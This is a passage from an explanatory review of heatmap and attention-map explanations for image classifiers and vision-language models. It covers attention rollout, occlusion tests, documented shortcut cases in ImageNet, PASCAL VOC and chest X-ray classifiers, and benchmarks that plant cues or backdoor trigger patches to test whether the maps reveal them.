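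$$A_l = \tfrac{1}{2}W_l + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

In the first layer of a two-layer network, patch A might give 0.2 of its attention to itself and 0.8 to patch B, while the class token attends only to itself. In the second layer, the class token gives all its attention to A, so the raw map of that layer shows only A. Rollout treats A after the first layer as 0.6 A and 0.4 B. The class token therefore ends up with 0.3 from A, 0.2 from B and 0.5 from its own earlier content, and the rollout map shows B as well as A.

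Rollout still ignores the values. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) adds that rollout weights every head equally and leaves out the final layers that turn the class token into scores. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* notes that rollout also isn't specific to a class.

Some bright spots on attention maps have little to do with the image. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) traced them to a few tokens with unusually large values. Training the networks with extra tokens, called registers, made the maps much cleaner. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) moved the unusual tokens to arbitrary positions in already trained networks. Moving them outside the image produced cleaner maps, and the networks performed about as well as those retrained with registers. If a researcher can choose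 where a bright spot appears, its location is poor evidence of what matters in the image.

### Attention compared with removal

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small language model that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. They made an occlusion map for text by replacing one word at a time with an "unknown" marker, then compared the drops in the model's score with attention. In the last layer, the average rank correlation over 2,000 sentences was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a larger model that judged the sentiment of sentences, they compared attention with gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.13.

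Results for image classifiers are also mixed. Rollout was one of the maps that passed the deletion test on the detector of AI-generated photographs, but in *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) it came last of four methods in a test that compares removing the least important patches first with removing the most important first. On ImageNet it scored 0.27, against 0.38 for the best method, and on a two-class test with VOC photographs it scored 0.15 against 0.46. One would expect the wider gap on VOC if the same map were used for both classes.

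The breast-scan study supports this explanation. Poolpol and colleagues averaged the gradient-based maps over all classes to compare them fairly with attention. Grad-CAM's deletion score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, putting it behind both raw attention and rollout but still ahead of a random order. Attention maps in that network contained information about which patches mattered, but not about which class they mattered for.

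Recent work has moved to vision-language models, which take a picture and text and write an answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested several on chest X-rays. For three versions of the medical model MedGemma, they covered each of 256 patches with grey and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer changed. The rank correlation between this change and the patch's raw attention ranged from −0.17 to −0.05, so patches with more attention tended very slightly to matter less. The correlation for the general model Qwen3-VL was −0.12.

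Another medical model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer without the X-ray 99.1% of the time, so the image had almost no effect that its attention could match. RISE maps of the MedGemma models were nearly uniform and had correlations of about 0.01, because hiding random parts of the image hardly changed the answers.

These correlations show that attention, averaged over heads and several middle layers, poorly predicts the effect of covering a patch in these models. They are too small to show that attention is systematically lower where the evidence is, and on a second collection of X-rays the correlations for MedGemma were slightly positive, at 0.05 to 0.06.

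Attention weights can still help predict the effect of removing a region if they are combined well. Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out long reasoning before they answer, in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*. They used the attention masking described earlier to block attention to random sets of regions, and recorded how much less likely the model's own text became. They fitted one weight for each attention head to predict those effects.

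On one model, the fitted combination of heads scored 0.72 for predicting the effect of removing regions, against 0.40 for a plain average of the heads and 0.31 for random values. Fitting the weights took 2,000 examples and about four and a half hours on one graphics processor, after which a map needed no further removals. Some heads are evidently much more informative about the output than others, and averaging hides this. The score may be lower when regions are covered with grey patches instead of removed by blocking attention, because blocking changes the same attention weights that the method uses for prediction.

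The effect of blocking attention also depends on what the model is asked to do. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blocked attention from the text to the patches that contained an object. Blocking it in certain layers made the models much worse at locating the object but left their ability to name it largely unchanged. The models may have identified the object from other patches that had already received information about it, or through layers where attention was not blocked.

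Changing the question can be more informative than looking at an attention map. In *VisionQ*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models which of several pictures was best on a named criterion, such as the preservation of thin structures. Six models kept 86% to 97% of their accuracy when asked only which picture was best overall, but their accuracy fell to about chance when the pictures were blank. The models therefore used the pictures but mostly ignored the criterion. The attention of a model trained for the task also changed little between criteria, which is consistent with that finding but would not have established it alone.

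### Comparing networks with people

Several projects have collected maps of what people find important in images and compared them with maps from networks. In 2016, Das and colleagues gave people blurred pictures and let them sharpen the regions they needed to answer a question. The attention maps of question-answering networks at the time did not match the regions people chose. In the online game ClickMe, Linsley and colleagues had players mark the parts of a photograph that would help a computer partner recognise the object, and collected nearly half a million maps.

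In 2022, Fel and colleagues used human maps of this kind to compare 84 image classifiers with people. They found a trade-off between a network's accuracy on ImageNet and its agreement with people about which regions mattered. They then trained networks to match the human maps as well as the labels, which improved both agreement and accuracy. They called this method harmonisation. Because it teaches a network to produce gradient maps that look human, the resulting agreement is weaker evidence about how the network works than agreement that arises without such training.

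Even when a network's map matches a person's without being trained to, the match shows only that the same regions matter to both. A person might recognise a cow's head by its shape and a network by the texture of its fur, and their maps could still be identical. Gibson, Wasserman and colleagues (2005), in *Applying bubbles to localize features that control pigeons' visual discrimination behavior*, found that pigeons trained to tell happy faces from neutral ones used features that overlapped with those people use, though this does not prove that pigeons understand happiness as people do.

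A difference between a network's map and people's maps doesn't prove that the network uses bad evidence either. Bonnar and colleagues gave their face tasks to a computer program that matched each masked picture against stored photographs, and its maps agreed only partly with people's. In Vinette and colleagues' study, a similar program relied heavily on the sides of the faces, which most people used much less. Those regions did distinguish the faces in the experiment, so it was reasonable to use them.

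Comparing a model with people can mislead when the comparison uses attention maps. On one collection in the X-ray study, the basic MedGemma model put 8.7% of its attention inside the boxes that radiologists had drawn, but 14.8% of the effect of covering patches fell there. Attention alone would therefore understate how much the model depended on the relevant anatomy.

A map that puts little of its heat inside a radiologist's outline is also hard to judge without a comparison. On another collection, no map of a vision-language model put more than 22% of its heat inside the outlines, but a specialised X-ray classifier used as a positive control reached only 21%, and it still did better than chance.

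Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested the radiologists' regions directly on CheXagent, a model built for chest X-rays. They covered each box, then a random region of the same size, and compared the effects on the model's answer. On one collection the difference was 0.04, with an interval that included zero, so there was no clear sign that the model relied on the regions the radiologists had marked. On the other, the difference was 0.57 with a grey fill and 0.69 with blur, which shows that the model did rely on them.

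## Documented cases where the heat falls on the background

Heat on the background may mean that the classifier relies on the background, but a misleading fill or too few random masks can also put heat there. A researcher can test which it is by changing the background feature, leaving the object alone and checking whether the classifier's answer changes. Researchers ran this kind of experiment in some of the best-known cases, but in others they only looked at the map. Most of the maps came from gradients or other internal values of the classifier, and only the whale study below used a sliding patch.

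Many researchers name these cases after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans relied on subtle facial expressions of the people questioning him. Because his answers were right, asking more questions in the same way would not have revealed this. He failed when he could not see the questioner's face, so the test that exposed him was a kind of occlusion experiment.

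### The source tag on horse photographs

The most famous case in image classification also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes. One was a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. The other, which learned a shortcut, was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that isn't a neural network. It describes the edges in many small patches, summarises those descriptions statistically and applies a linear formula to the summary. The two found horses about equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

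Lapuschkin and colleagues made their maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes the score backwards through the classifier, dividing it among the inputs of each step, so that the pixels' shares add up to the score. For one photograph, the network's map marked the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's map marked the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag like this at the bottom. Researchers had used the collection as a benchmark for nearly ten years, apparently without noticing the tags.

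The researchers edited photographs to test what the map suggested. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse. The classifier therefore needed the tag in the horse photograph, and the tag could produce the answer "horse" even when there was no horse. The published edits cover only a few photographs, but they leave little doubt that the classifier used the tag.

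The tag can't explain how the classifier recognised the other four fifths of the horse photographs. To find out, Lapuschkin and colleagues made maps for the whole class, shrank them to a common size and had a program group similar ones. They call this spectral relevance analysis. It found four groups of maps:

- maps that marked a horse and rider
- maps that marked the tag in upright photographs
- maps that marked the tag in wide photographs
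- maps that marked hurdles and other parts of a riding competition

The same analysis found a shortcut in the neural network, which had looked sound when people inspected its maps one by one. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had filled the space beside each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For aeroplanes, this usually produced a plain blue strip, and the network had learned to use the strip as evidence for "aeroplane". Padding the pictures differently strongly changed its output.

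The evidence that the Fisher vector classifier relies on water to recognise boats is weaker. Its maps for "boat" mostly marked water at the bottom of the picture. They also marked some boats as evidence against "boat", apparently because the boats blocked the water. The classifier labelled a photograph of a shipwreck on land "aeroplane", while the network still treated the wreck's outline as evidence for a boat. This fits with reliance on water, but a wreck differs from an ordinary boat in other ways too. Removing the water from ordinary boat photographs would be a cleaner test.

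Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why the classifiers differed. The Fisher vector classifier describes several fixed areas of the picture separately, so it can easily learn that a feature matters in one corner. The network had first been trained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection, and had already learned what many of the objects look like.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

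Chest X-rays contain many traces of where and how they were taken. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labeled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A network that could tell Mount Sinai X-rays from NIH ones could therefore do well on a mix of their images without detecting pneumonia.

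AUC is the probability that a random image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A convolutional network trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two together, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. It also did worse on Mount Sinai (0.805) and NIH (0.733) separately, where knowing the hospital doesn't help. Ranking the combined Mount Sinai and NIH images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

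Zech and colleagues trained one network to detect pneumonia and a second to identify the hospital each image came from. The second network was correct for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. The study's heatmaps come from this second network, and they highlight the image corners and a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. They show that the token helps to identify the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network used it.

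The second network did not need the token either. Its maps had 49 cells, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. Some of those cells may have picked up a token next to them, since a cell in the last layer responds to an area larger than itself. But clues to the hospital were evidently spread over much of the picture. This was not visible in the maps of single X-rays because Zech and colleagues had subtracted the average value from every cell, which left only the strongest places showing.

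In a separate experiment, Zech and colleagues tested whether a pneumonia network would use a patient's hospital to make its predictions. They selected five groups of 20,000 patients, drawing half of each group from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how the cases were split between the hospitals. They trained a new network on each group.

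| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on new images from the same hospitals, but none of that improvement carried over to Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the gap between the last two columns is clear in every row except the balanced one. In the original data, pneumonia was about 28 times as common at Mount Sinai as at NIH, a ratio between those in the last two rows. The experiment therefore confirms that these networks use the hospital's identity when it is informative, but it doesn't show which marks in the image identify the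 hospital.

Training on images from a single hospital doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Another network separated portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with brightness inverted. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%), so a network could use scanner type as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia even within one hospital.

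### COVID-19 and the letters on the film

Early COVID-19 detectors had a more extreme version of this problem. They often learned from positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated such a detector. They took 408 positive images from an online collection of figures from scientific papers and other web sources, and 112,120 negative images from NIH. The detector performed well on new images from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain.

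The researchers made maps with Expected Gradients, which adds up gradients along paths from reference images to the X-ray being explained. Some maps marked the lungs, where signs of the disease would be. Many also marked the letters that label the left or right side of the body, arrows added for publication, the edges of the image or the patient's shoulders.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested the letters directly by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The detector's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. For comparison, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the positive image's odds more than swapping the letters did, and only four raised the negative image's odds more.

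This is a stronger test than covering the letters with grey, because each image received real content from another X-ray and the random swaps showed how much of the effect could come from the seams. But the figures come from one pair of images, so they show that the detector can respond strongly to the letters, not how often it relies on them.

A similar test supported the heatmaps' emphasis on the shoulders. The shoulders tended to be at the top edge of positive images and slightly lower in negative ones. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 about 700-fold, a larger increase than 996 of 1,000 random patches produced. The heatmap of the altered image marked the shoulders, which the original image's heatmap had not.

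To look for differences that the maps might have missed, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones and the reverse. The networks altered the lungs, which suggests that real signs of disease were available to learn, but they also altered letters and borders. The detector usually assigned the redrawn images to the new class, so the changes included most of what it used. This doesn't show how much it relied on the lungs and how much on the letters.

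The drop in performance at new hospitals persisted when the researchers checked for other causes. The published figures might show unusually obvious cases of COVID-19, for example, but the gap remained when the researchers counted only Spanish X-rays in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. It also remained with simpler networks, and it appeared when they trained on the Spanish images and tested on the others, even though all the Spanish images came from one region.

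Some shortcuts would still work at a new hospital. The difference in shoulder position, for example, also existed in the Spanish data. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the detector's performance came from real signs of COVID-19, and that good results at another hospital may not rule out shortcuts.

Some shortcuts in COVID-19 data cover the whole image, as the compression shortcut did. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested COVID-19 collections with networks that were each built to detect one type of shortcut. In COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis. Three collections curated by medical professionals did not have these two shortcuts. If a network used sharpness, its map could still highlight the lungs and look medically sensible. *A Pipeline for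 Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that the problem is not limited to COVID-19 or to particular network designs, and that adding more data doesn't necessarily help.

Skin photographs raise the same concern because they can include rulers, ink marks or coloured patches, and a network can use any of these that appear more often with one diagnosis. According to Singla and Feizi (2021) in *Salient Imagenet*, a 2020 study by Bissoto, Valle and Avila found that skin-lesion detectors use irrelevant visual artefacts. An individual detector could be tested by adding an ink mark to a photograph of a harmless mole, which is equivalent to adding the source tag to the sports car.

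### Networks that learned without labels

Networks can learn shortcuts even without labels. Many current systems start from a network trained on unlabelled pictures, or on pictures with captions, that represents each picture as a list of numbers. Developers then train small classifiers on those numbers, so one flaw in the representation can affect many classifiers. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such flaws. They described the work in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), then published it as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

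These networks don't output class scores, so the researchers instead explained why a network represents two pictures as similar. Their method, BiLRP, extends relevance propagation to pairs of pictures. It divides the similarity among pairs of regions, one from each picture, and draws lines joining the regions in the pairs that contribute most.

One test applied PubMedCLIP, a network trained on medical images, to X-rays from the same two sources as DeGrave and colleagues' first detector. A COVID-19 classifier built on its representations had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged equally over the two classes. It classified every NIH image correctly, but its accuracy was only 75.2% on the online collection, which here included both positive and negative cases. It labelled 40% of the negative images in that collection as COVID-19. For two pairs of positive X-rays, BiLRP connected text-like marks that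 appeared in both images. If the collection's negative images have similar marks, that would help explain the false alarms. The published maps and error rates fit this explanation, but removing the text and checking whether the false alarms disappear would be a stronger test.

Kauffmann and colleagues found that CLIP, a general network trained to match pictures with captions, represented two photographs of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a logo in the lower left corner. Two other networks, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, relied on the truck itself. The researchers then put a logo on every test photograph, so that it no longer helped to distinguish types of truck. The accuracy of the classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5% across the eight types. Logos therefore affected the classifier's answers, but it still classified most photographs correctly when the logo carried no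 information.

Kauffmann and colleagues found a different problem in photographs of fish, where the similarity maps of all three networks marked the people and not the fish. When the researchers tested only photographs that included people, and balanced the classes, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% with SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% with BarlowTwins. This is weaker confirmation than adding a logo, because photographs with people may be harder to classify for other reasons, such as a smaller or partly hidden fish.

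Kauffmann and colleagues trace these shortcuts to how the networks learn. Text and faces help CLIP match a picture with its caption. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn by matching different crops of one photograph, and a person in the middle tends to appear in both crops. These features would still help with matching in a larger collection of pictures.

Kauffmann and colleagues found a serious flaw in a simple detector of manufacturing defects, even though its heatmaps mostly marked the real defects. The detector compares each picture with pictures of products without defects. Some of the heat fell on the background, and a second kind of map, which divided the score by fineness of detail as well as by location, showed that this background heat came mostly from very fine detail.

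They then switched to a program that smooths the pictures properly when shrinking them, which improved picture quality but removed much of the fine detail. The share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Someone who had checked only that the heat fell on the defects would not have expected this.

### Whales, snorkels and water

In other cases, the only evidence is a picture with heat in an unexpected place. In *Right whale recognition using convolutional neural networks*, Polzounov, Terpugova and colleagues (2016) tried to identify 38 individual whales from 924 photographs. Each right whale has a unique pattern of rough patches (callosities) on its head, and they expected the network to learn these patterns. To check, they made an occlusion map using a black square.

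Polzounov and colleagues' map showed heat on water and splashes, which they call disappointing. In the main text they write that the noisy areas contributed more than the callosities, but in the appendix they write only that the network "also takes into account some noise from water and splashes". They didn't change the water to test either description.

An occlusion map has no sampling noise, but the black fill could still explain the heat on the splashes, since a black square changes white foam far more than it changes a dark whale. The network also generalised poorly, identifying about 80% of the whales in its training photographs but only 15.3% in new ones, compared with 2.6% for guessing and 61% for the best of the simpler methods the researchers tried. If it had memorised its training photographs, it may well have memorised the splashes too. Putting the same whale in front of water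 from another photograph would show whether the splashes mattered.

In *UNBOX*, Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026) found a similar association with water in a standard ImageNet classifier. Their method needs only the classifier's output probabilities. A language model writes a short description, an image generator draws it, and the classifier scores the drawing for a chosen class. The language model then revises the description to raise the score, for up to 1,000 rounds. The result is a list of words for what the classifier associates with the class.

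Carnemolla and colleagues used Grad-CAM to see which parts of generated pictures mattered for classification. ResNet-50 often classified pictures of water, waves and sea animals as "snorkel" when the snorkel itself was not the main cue. It responded to the surrounding vegetation more than to the shape of the flower for "daisy". A vision transformer classified scenes of someone typing as "space bar", whether or not the key was visible, and classrooms as "library".

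If the classifier labels a generated picture "snorkel" when it contains no snorkel, something else in the picture was enough to produce that answer. A heatmap of an ordinary photograph doesn't show this. But a generated picture may differ from a photograph in ways that affect the classifier, and a word can join the list on weak evidence. The method takes its words from descriptions that scored a probability of at least 0.01 and keeps the five that score highest when drawn alone, so "water" can be on the list even if water alone gets a low "snorkel" score. Carnemolla and colleagues present these cases as qualitative examples and didn't test real photographs of snorkels with the water removed.

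### How common the problem is in ImageNet

Singla and Feizi searched systematically for spurious features, which often appear with an object but are not part of it. They call a feature core if it is always part of the object. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they took the five units in a network's second-to-last layer that contributed most to the class, which gave 1,160 combinations of class and unit. They used a network trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because the units of such networks tend to respond to things people can recognise.

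For each combination, five paid online workers judged whether the unit responded to the main object, to a separate object or to the background. They saw the five photographs that activated the unit most, heatmaps of where it responded, and versions of the photographs altered to activate it even more. The altered versions helped when the heat covered two things at once, such as a cougar and the wires in front of it in one photograph. The altered version of that photograph showed that the unit responded to the wires.

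By majority vote, 160 of the 1,160 features were judged spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes (40%) had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five features were spurious. The 40% figure can't be applied to all of ImageNet, because Singla and Feizi chose the classes on which several networks did best or worst. They also examined only five features per class, so they could have missed other spurious ones.

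For each feature, the researchers collected the class's 65 training photographs that activated the unit most. To check that the labels still applied, they asked workers to compare the strongest and weakest examples for each spurious feature. The heat fell on the same thing in 152 of 160 cases. The final collection, Salient ImageNet, has 52,521 photographs with maps of their core or spurious regions.

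These maps came from one network, so Singla and Feizi used them to test other networks. They added mild random noise to the marked regions, leaving the contents recognisable, and measured how much accuracy fell. They avoided black patches because these create out-of-distribution images.

The clearest example is "drake", a male duck. A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of the intact photographs. Adding noise to any one spurious region, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding noise to any one core region, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points.

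The large drops are good evidence that the surroundings affect this network's answers. The small drops are harder to interpret, because a duck's head and body may be redundant, like the toy cow's head and tail.

In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, corrupting at least one such feature lowered accuracy by 20 points more than corrupting some core feature did. This is a lenient standard, since it can compare the most damaging spurious feature with the least damaging core one. Singla and Feizi also added noise to all the known spurious regions of a photograph at once, or to all the known core regions. In four standard networks, accuracy fell by similar amounts in both cases at every noise level. Corrupting all the regions of one kind together makes redundant parts less of a problem. The result suggests that the networks depended on these surroundings about as much as on the objects,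 at least in photographs chosen because the features were prominent.

### When the background is good evidence

By Singla and Feizi's definition, water is spurious for a duck because it is not part of a duck. A classifier may still be right to use water, since a small or blurred object may be impossible to identify without its usual surroundings.

A made-up example shows how context can help and then mislead. Suppose a classifier must tell boats from trucks, and that it sees both equally often. In its training data, water appears in 90% of boat photographs and 5% of truck photographs. A blurred shape looks twice as likely to be a boat as a truck. If there is water in the picture, the odds become

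$$2 \times \frac{0.90}{0.05} = 36$$

to 1 in favour of a boat. If there is no water, they become

$$2 \times \frac{0.10}{0.95} \approx 0.21$$

to 1, or almost 5 to 1 in favour of a truck. Both answers are reasonable for photographs like those in the training data.

Suppose someone uses the classifier in a boatyard, where boats and trucks both stand on dry land. The lack of water no longer helps distinguish them, so the odds should stay at 2 to 1 in favour of a boat. The classifier still outputs "truck". Its use of water hasn't changed, and a heatmap would look the same in both places. Whether the water is legitimate evidence depends on where people use the classifier.

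The husky and wolf classifier that relied on snow is another case where the background was informative only in the training data. The source tag on the horse photographs is easier to judge, because it reflects how someone assembled the collection and has no lasting connection with horses. Water does have a lasting connection with boats, so a program that sorts holiday photographs could reasonably use it to recognize them, but a program that searches beaches for wrecked boats could not.

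Doctors treat a pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, by inserting a tube into the chest. Zech and colleagues point out that such tubes often appear in the NIH X-rays labelled with the condition, so a network might learn to detect the tube instead of the trapped air. The tube is good evidence at any hospital that the patient has or had a pneumothorax, but it is inserted only after a doctor has made the diagnosis. In an emergency department, the network could therefore miss the untreated patients who most need to be diagnosed.

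Portable scanners are a less clear-cut case. Hospitals use them for patients who are too ill to go to the radiology department, and Zech and colleagues warn that a network could assign a higher probability of pneumonia to an image just because it came from a portable scanner. The scanner is relevant if the task is to estimate who is likely to be ill, but not if a doctor wants to know what the lungs show. The doctor already knows that the patient was too ill to be moved, so if the network uses the scanner, the same fact is counted twice, in the network's answer and in the doctor's own judgement.

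## Planted shortcuts and the people who read the maps

In practice, people discover shortcuts when they notice something odd, often on a map, so these cases don't show how often maps miss a shortcut. To measure this, researchers plant a shortcut by adding a cue, such as a watermark, to the training images of one class. They train a network on the data, confirm that it relies on the cue, and check whether a map marks it. They can also show people the maps and ask whether they would trust the network.

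### Snow behind the wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues planted a shortcut to test LIME, their method of fitting a linear formula to the scores of randomly masked images. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They trained a simple classifier on these, using features from an early layer of a pretrained network. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour or pose.

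The researchers showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight were right. The other two were a wolf without snow labelled "husky" and a husky on snow labelled "wolf". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME maps and answered again.

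| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 students therefore named the background only after seeing the maps. Some might have done so on a second look without maps, since both errors pointed to snow, but the experiment had no comparison group to test this. It also didn't include a sound classifier, so it doesn't show whether the maps would have lowered trust in one too.

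### Making sure the network needs the cue

A planted cue is a fair test of a heatmap only if the network uses the cue. To address this, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) compared two networks trained on the same 100,000 pictures. Each picture showed an object from one of ten classes, such as dogs or backpacks, pasted into a scene from one of ten classes, such as bedrooms or bamboo forests. One network learned to name the object and the other to name the scene.

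Without the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about the level of guessing, while the scene network's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. A good map should therefore put more heat on the object for the object network than for the scene network. This comparison doesn't require knowing exactly how much heat the object should get.

Yang and Kim also varied how useful a cue was. They trained ten scene networks, pasting a dog into every picture of one scene class for the first network, two classes for the second, and so on up to all ten. When only bamboo forests contained a dog, removing it lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%, but removing it made almost no difference when seven or more classes contained one. The heat that Grad-CAM put on the dog closely followed these drops, while Guided Backpropagation showed the dog's outline every time.

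In another test, the researchers adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it to a scene barely changed the network's output. All the methods except Grad-CAM and the plain gradient still put much more heat on that area in over 80% of the pictures.

The comparison didn't include occlusion or random-mask maps. An occlusion map measures outputs directly, but it could still fail the last test. Replacing the original scenery with the dog doesn't change the output, but putting a grey square in the same place might.

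Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, used the whole background as the planted shortcut. They put every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, and trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. The network classified 97% of the backgrounds correctly when shown them without an animal.

Adebayo and colleagues compared 15 kinds of map with an ideal map that marked only the background. The maps from LIME and KernelSHAP, two methods that hide random combinations of regions, had structural similarities of 0.59 and 0.58 to the ideal. They also made a second standard for each method by weighting the ideal map with that method's map of the background alone. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on this standard, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps identify the shortcut.

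The second standard is lenient because a method can score well just by giving similar maps with and without the animal. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the picture, scored highest on this standard, at 0.98, but its similarity to the plain ideal map was only 0.075.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) object to the ideal map itself in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They trained a network on the same kind of pictures and found it could do well with the background alone, the animal alone or both. High accuracy on empty backgrounds shows that the background is sufficient, but not that the network ignores the animal. A map that marked both could therefore be correct.

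They make a similar objection to Yang and Kim's pasted dogs, since a network could recognise a bamboo forest without using the dog. But the drop from 97% to 78% shows that at least one of Yang and Kim's networks did use it.

### Random labels

Zhou and colleagues' remedy was to make the original picture useless for predicting the label. They collected photographs of pairs of bird species that a network easily confused, then kept each label with probability $r$ and switched it otherwise. Without an added cue, no classifier can then have an expected accuracy above $\max(r, 1-r)$, which is 50% at $r = 0.5$. They then altered only the pictures whose new label was positive, by adding a watermark or by changing the blur, brightness, hue or noise in part of the picture. A network with high accuracy on the resulting dataset must be using the alteration.

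They trained 100 networks this way, and 70% of them got more than 95% of test pictures right. For these networks, nearly all of a map's heat should fall in the altered region. None of the five methods tested (SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient) did this consistently. SHAP did best. When the altered region covered 40% of the picture, it received 69% of SHAP's heat on average, compared with 40% for a random map. The study didn't include sliding-patch or RISE maps.

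Shapley values also give an expected result when the original picture is partly informative. Suppose a network is always right with the cue and right half the time with nothing visible. If the original features alone would make it right with probability $r$, the cue's share of the credit is

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-0.5) + (1-r)\big]}{1-0.5} = 1.5 - r$$

The first term in the brackets is the gain from adding the cue to nothing, and the second is the gain from adding it to the original features. At $r = 0.8$, the cue should get 70% of the heat, or more if the network makes poor use of the original features. SHAP's heat on the watermark fell as expected when $r$ rose. For the other kinds of alteration, even SHAP didn't follow the rule.

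The maps also detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. If only positive pictures have a watermark, an empty corner is good evidence for the negative class. A method that hides regions can remove a watermark but can't easily create one, as Zhou and colleagues point out for LIME. Occlusion maps have the same weakness. Covering an empty corner with grey still leaves it without a watermark, so the score may not change even though the network used the corner.

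The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives an example of heatmaps that mark an empty corner. Its network had learned that a white square in the corner means "automobile", and it classified 98.0% of marked test pictures correctly but only 63.0% of unmarked ones. On marked pictures, the highest point of the map fell on the square 96% of the time for the gradient and 100% of the time for Grad-CAM. On unmarked pictures, it still fell in that corner 56% of the time for the gradient and 92% for Grad-CAM. The textbook takes this as a reason to prefer Grad-CAM. The corner probably does matter to this network even when it is empty, but someone who didn't know about the square would see heat on an empty corner and might dismiss it as an error.

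### Stickers that force an answer

A few tests include occlusion with a sliding patch. They borrow an attack in which someone trains a network to give a chosen answer whenever a small trigger appears in the picture. *What Do You See?* (2020) proposes using such networks to test heatmaps, because the trigger's pixels are the main cause of the wrong answer and the tester knows where they are.

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) applied this idea to 100 photographs with trigger patches. Most methods highlighted the trigger poorly. LIME and a sampling method for Shapley values did slightly better on average than an edge detector that doesn't use the network. Only occlusion beat the edge detector consistently.

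This is good evidence for occlusion maps, but a trigger patch is an unusually easy case for them. The patch is compact and nothing else in the picture supports the forced answer, so covering it should change the score sharply. According to the paper, occlusion has trouble with very small features, large features and sets of features.

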